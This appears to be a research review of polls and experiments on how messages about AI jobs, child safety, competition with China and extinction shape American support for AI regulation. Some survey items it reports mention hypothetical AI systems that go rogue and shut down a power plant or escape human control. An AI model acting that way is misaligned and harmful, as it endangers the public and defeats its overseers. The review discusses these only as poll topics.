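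None of these studies shows whether warnings about job losses or complaints about profits are more persuasive, because the main ones combine the two. The pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment mentions both lost jobs and tech tycoons, and the stability plan mentions both mass unemployment and greedy corporations. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: one that reads only about job losses, one only about profits, one about both and one about neither. Comparing the first and third groups would show what the complaint about profits adds to a warning about jobs.

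### From jobs to catastrophic risk

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who come to support regulation out of fear for jobs will also support rules against catastrophic risks, such as safety tests for the most powerful models. The three-country study came close, but its option for stronger AI regulation was about privacy, data collection and facial recognition.

Two other experiments suggest that concern about one harm can increase support for wider restrictions. According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models doing the main tasks of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete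 stop to AI development and use. Warnings about jobs might have a similar effect.

The support may also not carry over, because a jobs guarantee paid for by a tax on AI companies might calm the public, as age limits on chatbots might, and would give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth. Slower development would address both concerns better, but Menon and Zhang's participants did not become more favourable to new policies even when they read that AI might replace them within two years.

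A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group a warning about jobs and another group nothing, then ask both about independent safety testing, legal liability for disasters and a pause on the most powerful models. They would also need to ask about a jobs guarantee, and describe it to some participants as already in place, to see whether support for the other rules falls when people feel their jobs are safe.

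## Messages about harm to children

The evidence goes a little further on harm to children than on jobs, because one American survey asked the same voters about a teenager's suicide and about disasters such as a terrorist attack. It also tested whether candidates gain support by promising to make AI companies pay for harming children. Toscano and Stone ran the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, and it is the same one that tested quotations from the Pope and others without naming the speakers. It combined a national sample with extra respondents in five Republican-leaning states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and in Michigan, which is closely divided.

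### The candidate experiment

Each respondent considered one candidate in their own district for the 2026 elections. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the candidate's party and which of three AI policies the candidate supported: laws making AI companies liable for harms to children, laws limiting state regulation of AI, or faster permits for power generation for AI data centres. Almost 6,200 people took part, so about 1,000 saw each of the six combinations. Respondents then said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

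net effect = (share more likely) − (share less likely)

The table shows the direction of the net effect. "Harris voters" include liberals who didn't vote in 2024, and "Trump voters" include conservatives who didn't.

| Candidate's position | Harris voters | Trump voters nationally | Trump voters in the six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harms to children | Positive | Positive | Positive in all six |
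| Limit state AI laws | Strongly negative | Close to neutral | More negative, above all in Louisiana and Michigan |
| Speed up power permits for data centres | Strongly negative | Close to neutral | More negative |

Liability for harms to children was the only position that helped candidates with both groups, and it helped most when the candidate belonged to the voter's own party. The states differed little, though voters in Kentucky were slightly less hostile to the industry and those in Louisiana, Michigan and Utah were slightly more hostile.

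Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support among voters of both parties in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but Trump voters favoured them in the states where he did worst. The second result contradicts Toscano and Stone's own claim that no position friendly to the industry wins votes. They grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so part of the pattern is more likely to be due to chance.

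The results for single states are the least certain. Utah had just over 500 respondents, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), so only about 170 saw each position. If those 170 were split evenly between two parties, each group would have about 85 people. If 40% of one group said "more likely" and 20% "less likely", the net effect would be +20 points, with a margin of error of about ±16 points.

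Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about changing their vote should be taken "with a grain of salt". A loyal Republican may answer that a position makes him more likely to vote for the Republican, whom he would have supported anyway. His answer raises the net effect without changing the election result. When Blue Rose Research measured support for candidates directly, a message about putting children's safety first added only 1.3 points.

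Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the three positions, but it can't show how much the mention of children contributed, because no respondent saw a candidate who wanted companies to be liable for terrorist attacks or for harm in general. Such a candidate might have done just as well. Toscano and Stone also infer from voters' reactions to candidates who supported preemption that voters want one who opposes it, but no respondent saw such a candidate.

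The institute had publicly opposed preemption several times before the survey. It publicised the results in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, which calls policies to speed up AI a "political loser" for Republicans and omits the warning about reported vote shifts. Toscano and Stone say they kept the wording neutral, and mention that some respondents accused them of favouring the industry. Those complaints came from people who strongly dislike AI, so they are weak evidence of neutrality. The choice of positions probably matters more than the wording. Protecting children is an attractive goal, whereas "limiting state AI regulation" gives voters no reason to support it. A supporter of preemption would have described it as replacing fifty sets of state rules with one national set.

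### Children and catastrophe in the same survey

Toscano and Stone also described five harms and asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties for each.

| What the AI system did | Voters who wanted major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
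| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters wanted to punish companies for the two disasters as often as for a teenager's suicide. Support for punishment seems to depend on how serious the harm is, since the study-help question also involved a young person but got the least support. In the six states, support was mostly a little above the national average, especially for the suicide and the two disasters.

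This result is compatible with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, although children came second there and existential risk came last. People answering a question about liability assume that the harm has happened, so they can favour a penalty for a rogue system without believing that one will ever exist. A campaign message has to make people believe in the harm and care about it. A terrorist attack and a power-plant shutdown are also less extreme than human extinction, and weapons of mass destruction came third in the message test, just behind children.

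A May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans also found almost equal support for protection against both kinds of harm. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families. But the questions mentioned no cost or delay, and most voters also wanted tests for each of 11 more specific harms, so their answers are weak evidence of which harm would persuade them.

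### Why the message may appeal to both parties

Concern about harm to children differs little by party. Newsom's *American Voters Support State-Level AI Regulation* (2026) reports that about 80% of voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, including 82% of Harris voters and 77% of Trump voters. Support was higher for a more specific proposal. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 93% of Harris voters and 96% of Trump voters in a September 2025 poll wanted to stop companies from offering minors chatbots that engage in sexual conversations.

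Mentioning children may also change what people think of other policies. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* describes a survey of 1,022 voters about a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering as part of a budget bill. The group, which campaigns on children's use of technology, found that 59% of voters and 50% of Republicans opposed the ban. When voters were told that blocking state laws could weaken protections for children, 70% of all voters and 68% of Republicans opposed it.

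The 18-point difference among Republicans suggests that the argument about children works particularly well on them. But the pollster didn't randomly assign people to the two questions. The second question also left out the budget bill, which many Republicans may have wanted to pass, and gave an argument against the ban but none for it.

These messages may appeal to people because they name a victim, blame a company and propose a familiar remedy. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for election candidates, does all three. It names Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who also killed himself, and blames companies for designing chatbots that manipulate children. It then advises candidates to say that Americans don't need "vast, complicated regulation", only companies that take steps to prevent harm and are held accountable when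 they don't. A separate part on catastrophic risks mentions no victim and proposes testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

A named victim makes the harm easier to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They also argue that people engage more with a danger they can relate to their own lives, as a parent can with the death of a child. They took both ideas from general psychology and had no experiment showing that either explains reactions to AI.

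When voters can blame a company, they are also less likely to see the problem as purely private, which is how many saw the threat to their jobs. Parents may still blame themselves or each other. In a survey reported in *Utah & AI* (Monson, 2026), Utah voters strongly believed that parents are responsible for children's safety with AI, with companies and schools in supporting roles. They did not think the government should be responsible, though they broadly supported regulating AI in many areas.

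Liability fits that combination of views unusually well because it lets parents sue a company without putting the government in charge of their children. It is also familiar in Utah, where a 2024 law lets parents hold social media companies liable for harm that algorithms do to their children, according to the Utah House of Representatives' *Utah Leads the Nation on Social Media and Child Safety* (2026). A conservative who would oppose a new federal AI agency could support giving parents the same right to sue chatbot companies.

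Nobody has tested the three features separately. An experiment could describe the same death to every participant but vary whether the text names the victim, whether it names the company, and whether it proposes a lawsuit or a new regulator.

### Searches after the suicide cases

Trippenbach and colleagues found some evidence of public interest in Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is relative to its own peak or to other terms. They compared searches for "AI suicide", "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the press covered the deaths of a Belgian man, Setzer and Raine, respectively. The August 2025 increase was very large.

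Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero on the same scale and rose at about the same time as searches for Raine's case. Neither the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction nor Britain's AI Safety Summit had produced a comparable increase. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the statement came out in May 2023. They had a smaller peak in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to coverage of the suicide.

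The timing suggests that a child's death made some people curious about rules for AI, but it can't show that anyone changed their mind. People search for a story because it is in the news, and someone who blames the parents types the same words as someone who wants to sue the company. The data also don't show whether the people who looked up the suicide were the ones who looked up regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

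Many parents were worried before Raine's case became news. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried that their child might form a friendship with one.

Toscano and Stone surveyed voters about four months after the peak in searches. Of those with children at home, 39% worried about how technology is changing childhood and 38% about what AI means for their children's job prospects. More worried about health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). The list of worries had no item on chatbots and mental health, so it may understate concern about the harm in Raine's case.

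### Whether child safety leads to rules on catastrophe

The demands of parents' groups give some support to the objection that campaigns about children will end in age limits for chatbots. The National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) lists what the group demanded from Congress in March 2026: content warnings, notifications to parents, parental controls, age verification and no preemption of stronger state laws. A company could meet the first four demands without testing whether its most powerful model can help a terrorist or escape human control.

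The opposition to preemption could matter more for catastrophic risk, because if voters' concern for children stops Congress from overriding the states, the states also remain free to regulate the most powerful models. But President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted protections for children, which could satisfy worried parents while leaving other state safety laws open to challenge.

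Utah's HB 286 would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for reducing harms both to children and to the public. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, 90% of voters in a state survey supported requiring safety protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children". Because the question combines two aims, someone who cared only about children would have said yes. The result is poor evidence of support for rules on catastrophe, although answers to the liability questions suggest that many voters would support such rules too.

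Despite the bill's child-safety provisions, the White House told Utah lawmakers in a February 2026 memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable (Deseret News, 2026). The memo gave no further explanation, so it isn't clear whether the administration objected to the rules on children, the rules on catastrophic risk or both.

Combining the subjects also makes it easier to question a campaign's motives. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* pointed out that funders of AI safety work backed groups active in Utah. The Secure AI Project, which supported HB 286, replied that it worked with both parties to protect "children and the public" from severe harm.

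Liability may also do less to prevent a catastrophe than the survey's equal percentages suggest. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to fix a chatbot that endangers teenagers, because courts can make it pay for each death. If a disaster cost more than the company was worth, the company could pay only part of the damage, so the threat would be weaker for the largest harms. Tests before release would not depend on the company's ability to pay, but they would have to cover catastrophic risks specifically, because checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

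## Messages about national security and competition with China

People who see AI as a national security issue may want stricter or looser rules, depending on the threat they have in mind. If terrorists could use a chatbot to make a weapon, or foreign spies could steal a powerful model, the obvious remedies are tests before release, better security at AI companies, and export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and software to rival countries. If the danger is that China will build the most powerful AI first, any rule that slows American companies looks harmful.

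Technology executives and investors have done much to spread the second version. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, used the same argument to oppose testing in June 2026. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, quotes his warning that with an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, "we could lose this AI race to China". The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, says industry interests have also used the race to argue against antitrust law.

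Democrats as well as Republicans talk about the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell both talking about beating China at a hearing in May 2025. Fear of China can also justify public spending. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress alarmed Americans in early 2025, I&I/TIPP (2025) found that a majority feared losing the lead in AI and wanted more government investment.

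### Polls on caution against speed

When pollsters make Americans choose between caution and speed, large majorities choose caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Men, Republicans, conservatives and people over 65 were more likely than others to choose speed, but most of them still chose caution.

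Gallup asked a similar question for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with American technological competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of respondents wanted to keep rules on safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want a result so strongly in favour of rules.

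The AI Policy Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 poll on trust in tech executives, has asked about the choice in several ways. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans how the country should use its lead, as TIME reported. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should focus on reviewing advanced models or on helping companies develop them quickly. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

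| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules, even if development is slower | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
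| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Review advanced models before release for serious risks | Avoid new review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |

In the 2026 question, the institute listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure as reasons for review. The option for speed didn't mention any harm from a rival getting ahead. A supporter of faster development could have written a more frightening version, with Chinese hackers or weapons in place of "foreign competitors".

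The polling firm Change Research described the downside of caution more plainly when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about stricter AI rules that might give China the lead. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred the rules, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

### How the alternative changes the answer

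In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, answers depended heavily on the alternative offered. Only 19% chose to help American companies develop AI quickly when the alternative was a check for bioweapons. But when the institute asked the same people about their main goal for AI policy, 71% chose keeping AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% chose "the freedom to innovate". Supporters of export controls and supporters of racing could both cite the 71% as evidence for their position.

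Respondents favor caution by a smaller margin when neither option describes a disaster. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) describes a poll on whether a second Trump administration should prioritize keeping the country ahead of China on AI or keeping Americans safe from it. Respondents favored safety by 15 points, compared with 50 points in the institute's question about reviewing models. The polls were two years apart, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

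America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, tested whether raising the threat of China would change people's views on AI development. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred to let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. When the project asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50% and support for fast development rose to 33%, reducing the margin in favour of limits from 47 points to 17.

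This is the largest shift towards speed in any of these polls. But as with the Harvard talk, there was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Participants also heard about the threat from China without an equally strong warning about unsafe AI, yet half of them still wanted limits.

Other questions make it hard to sound unworried. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) first told 2,076 voters that China's latest models had caught up with American ones. They could then call this a threat to national security (47%), call it a threat to the economy and jobs (30%) or say they weren't concerned (23%). Anyone who was slightly concerned had to pick one of the two threats.

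Anyone who warns about losing America's lead also assumes that people think America has one. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI and 36% thought China was ahead. Most of the rest called the two equal or weren't sure. But in a poll by the British firm Public First, which Dahlkamp reports, just over half of Americans saw their country as the dominant AI power. Pew also found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, with Republicans more likely to say so (54%) than Democrats (34%).

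Question order may also matter. In January 2026, 50% of likely voters supported export controls on AI and 23% opposed them, according to AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026). When the institute repeated the question word for word in June, 64% were in favour and 16% against, a change too large for sampling error to explain. But in January this was the first question about AI, whereas in June it followed ten others, several of them about bioweapons, cyberattacks or losing control of AI. Those questions may have made people feel more protective, or news between the polls may have changed their minds.

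Two neighbouring questions in the January survey also reveal little about the effect of mentioning China, because they described different bills. Respondents supported a bill requiring safety tests by 76% to 10% when opponents complained of slower innovation and too much government control. They supported a second bill by only 58% to 23% when opponents warned that it could "let China get ahead". But the second bill made testing voluntary and reduced the liability of companies whose models passed, which many people may have disliked for reasons unrelated to China.

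### Working with other countries

Pollsters get equally varied answers about international cooperation, especially from Republicans. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May that allowed only two answers. The other two polls in the table are from the Gallup and AI Policy Institute surveys.

| Poll | Choice | All | Republicans |
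|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | 51% to 49% | About 60% for acting independently |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose working with other countries on shared safety standards | 55% to 26% | 49% to 33% |
| Vigers and Lall | Advance AI with many allies, with a few close allies, or alone | 42%, 19% and 14% | 19% for working alone |

The phrase "other countries" may have made some people think of China, while Gallup asked only about allies and friendly countries. The AI Policy Institute read respondents arguments on both sides, including the objection that China would continue without restrictions, and shared standards still got more support.

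The most detailed study of this question comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 72% answered 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% gave the maximum. Concern about China leading was almost identical, with 72% answering 6 or higher and 38% giving the maximum.

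Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

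The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may distrust everyone on the list. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one in five Americans trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The question was also about running AI systems, not regulating them. A person might want a public-private partnership to operate a model and Congress to write the rules.

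Sargent and colleagues also used a statistical model to see which attitudes went with which choice, holding age, sex, income and other attitudes constant. For each option, the model gives a coefficient that shows how the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" change with each extra point of concern about China:

change in odds = e^(coefficient × difference in points)

The coefficient for choosing the US government was 0.135, so someone who rated their concern about China at 10 had about twice the odds of choosing it (e^0.675 ≈ 1.96) as someone who rated their concern at 5. Concern about China was also associated with choosing private firms, but had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership, which people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose. These are correlations, so they don't show that telling people about China would make them prefer American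 control.

RAND had already published the same ratings with a different emphasis. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public agrees that AI is a contest the country must win. The ratings show that people want the country to lead, but respondents did not have to trade any safety for that lead.

### An experiment on the arms race

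Large randomised experiments on these messages are scarce. The most relevant dates from 2018, when the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at the University of Oxford, ran a nationally representative American survey through YouGov. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read a short news article:

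- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

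Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not significantly raise support for cooperation. The article quoting Hawking had no clear effect, although it also warned of war. The quotations differed in both speaker and content, so the experiment can't show why only one had a clear effect. With three articles and two outcomes, there is also roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one result would look significant even if none of the articles had any effect.

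The call to stay ahead of China did not increase support for military investment, but this doesn't show that talk of a race has no effect. The control group also read an introduction about the race, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding an article. It also measured support for military investment rather than for safety rules, and took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

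Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05). This fits later polls in which people want both leadership and rules. The article quoting Musk seems to have made people more likely to think they had to choose between the two policies.

### Whether campaigners should talk about a race

Critics of racing language worry mainly about its effect on China. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, accepts that an us-versus-them message wins government support, but argues that it also gives China a reason to join a dangerous race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China does not appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but might feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Americans could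 then point to China's response as proof that they had been right to race. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a centre at a leading Chinese university, also warns that treating the relationship mainly as a race will deepen mistrust.

Messages about competition with China could also make it harder for a campaign to win support for a treaty later. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Someone who hears for years that China steals American technology may support export controls but reject a treaty. The 2018 experiment gives this worry little support, since the article about staying ahead had no clear effect on willingness to cooperate. But the experiment tested the effect of reading one article, which may be very different from the effect of hearing the same message for years.

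The main argument for security messages is that security-minded conservatives and officials will listen to them when they ignore other warnings about AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that more Republicans than Democrats support export controls (72% to 61%) and testing models for national security risks (65% to 56%). In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Trump voters also responded more strongly than others to warnings about weapons of mass destruction.

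Security officials seem receptive too. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers between April and July 2026. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that over half rated the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they found acceptable, and that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. Nearly all had worked on AI policy, so their views may differ from those of other officials.

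These findings support talking about security, but not about a race with China. A campaigner can warn a conservative about bioweapons and stolen models without adding that America must win whatever the risks. Opponents will still bring up China, so the campaigner needs an answer.

One answer to voters who fear losing to China is that China has strict rules of its own. Chinese developers must register their models and test them extensively before releasing them to the public (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and a model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". The rules delayed some releases by months and drove some companies out of generative AI, but they did not stop Chinese developers from catching up with American ones. Many of the questions check for political obedience, though, and Chinese companies might have caught up faster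 without them. None of these polls or experiments tested whether this answer reassures voters.

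## Fatalism, dismissal and suspicion of hype

An alarming message about AI can fail in several ways. People may avoid it because it is unpleasant, or hear it and not believe it. They may believe it but think nothing can be done (fatalism). Or they may suspect the speaker of talking up AI's power to sell it or to gain influence (suspicion of hype).

A message that fails in one of these ways usually leaves people's views unchanged. It backfires only if its audience ends up further from the view it promotes than a control group does. The table shows what a randomised experiment would find in each case.

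| What happens | Belief in the danger | Willingness to act | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Little change | Little change | People skip the message or stop reading |
| Disbelief | Little change | Little change | People can repeat the argument but reject it |
| Fatalism | Rises | Little change | People say that nothing would help |
| Hype suspicion | Little change | Little change | Trust in the speaker falls |
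| Backfire | Falls, or | falls | The control group ends up closer to the message's view |

The same message can raise one measure of support and lower another. Battiston and colleagues found that the balanced speech about AI and jobs in their experiment raised demand for political intervention but made people less willing to sign a petition. The hardest failure to detect in a survey is people avoiding the message, because researchers pay participants to read to the end.

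### Why people might avoid the subject

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. One is fear of death. According to terror management theory, people manage this fear by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values, and they defend both more strongly when reminded of death. Someone who reads that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI would therefore dismiss the message.

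Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling:

size after n doublings = starting size × 2ⁿ

Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. After three years, or six doublings, the length is 64 hours. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the length to keep growing by one hour every six months would predict only seven. Trippenbach and colleagues think this kind of underestimate is why scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, seem unrealistic to many readers.

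Their remaining reason is that extinction has no link to anyone's personal experience. Most people know about AI takeovers from films such as *The Terminator*, so the idea is easy to dismiss as fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these three explanations from research on other subjects. Their test recorded which messages people picked. It didn't measure whether respondents were thinking about death, misjudging growth or finding the danger remote, so the low ranking of extinction doesn't confirm any of the three.

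Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence fits poorly with the idea that fear of death makes people turn away. Weapons of mass destruction came third in the message test, and people searched eagerly for news about suicides linked to chatbots, though both subjects involve death. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and all had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That explains why the film felt real, but not why such a vivid reminder of death didn't make viewers turn away.

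They base the point about personal experience on the self-reference effect, which is mainly a finding about memory. People remember information better when they connect it to themselves, but they can still worry about dangers to others. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. A lack of personal connection evidently doesn't stop people worrying, though it may stop them acting.

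### How terror management theory has fared

In the standard experiment on terror management theory, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, everyone rates an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

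Psychologists have reported this result many times, but large attempts to repeat it have mostly failed. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories, some advised by the original researchers, repeated a classic 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants and couldn't reproduce the finding under any conditions. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) also reported a series of failed replications.

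In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) pooled 64 results on a related idea, that the effect of a death reminder depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results and researchers' selective reporting of analyses, they got estimates between −0.36 and 0.15, several of which were indistinguishable from zero. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical post on the Replication Index blog, suggests that a newer review of more than 800 studies may discredit terror management theory altogether.

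Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories across 11 countries and confirmed one part of the theory, that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. The effect was stronger when the researchers measured it immediately. The evidence is weaker for the next step, on which Trippenbach and colleagues rely, that these thoughts make people defend their existing views.

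People may avoid warnings of extinction because they are unpleasant to read. Researchers could test this by letting participants choose among several AI articles by headline and recording how long they spend on each. If people avoid extinction warnings because the subject reminds them of death, they should also avoid an article about AI-designed pandemics.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

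The best evidence on disbelief comes from a 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. In its earlier survey, weighted to match the population, 59% had agreed and 26% had disagreed. For the follow-up, it recruited 1,101 people through Prolific and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could be counted under more than one theme.

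| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The statement's wording probably explains much of the top result. It puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse may still want strict rules for AI. Others named climate change, which isn't in the statement. Among people younger than the sample's median age, 43.3% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older people.

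Many of the other objections concerned what AI could do at the time. One person had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Such comments are less convincing now, and the shares in the table would probably be different today. Some people also assumed that a danger which hasn't arrived needs no preparation, and better AI doesn't necessarily change that belief. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparation has to start early.

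The list has no category for fatalism or suspicion of hype, but this is only weak evidence that these views were rare. A fatalist could agree with the statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority while expecting the effort to fail, and Rethink Priorities didn't analyse the comments of people who agreed. It also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones when asked.

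### Believing the danger and feeling powerless

Many people believe that AI could destroy humanity but don't treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top issue.

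The headline's claim that voters "don't care" overstates their answers. Some of these voters may feel powerless, but others may think extinction is far off or worry more about paying rent. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. To separate fatalists from the rest, a pollster would have to ask whether laws or public pressure could reduce the risk.

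In the Seismic Foundation's research, Trippenbach and colleagues report that people described AI and technological change as something that happens to them, which suggests they feel powerless. In *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a technology founder argues that the story of extinction leaves people feeling powerless because it has no survivor to root for and no role for them. The founder credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, but it doesn't appear in their paper.

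Psychologists have studied a similar problem in health campaigns that use fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into acting. In an influential model that Kim Witte published in 1992, people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If it does, they consider whether they can do anything that would work. Those who see a remedy try to reduce the danger, while those who see none try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the threat or not thinking about it. The model explains avoidance and disbelief as results of feeling powerless, without a separate theory about death.

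Research generally finds that fear appeals persuade people, and that they work better when they suggest an effective action. But in two older experiments cited in *Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), stronger fear didn't make people more likely to accept advice about toothbrushes or smoking.

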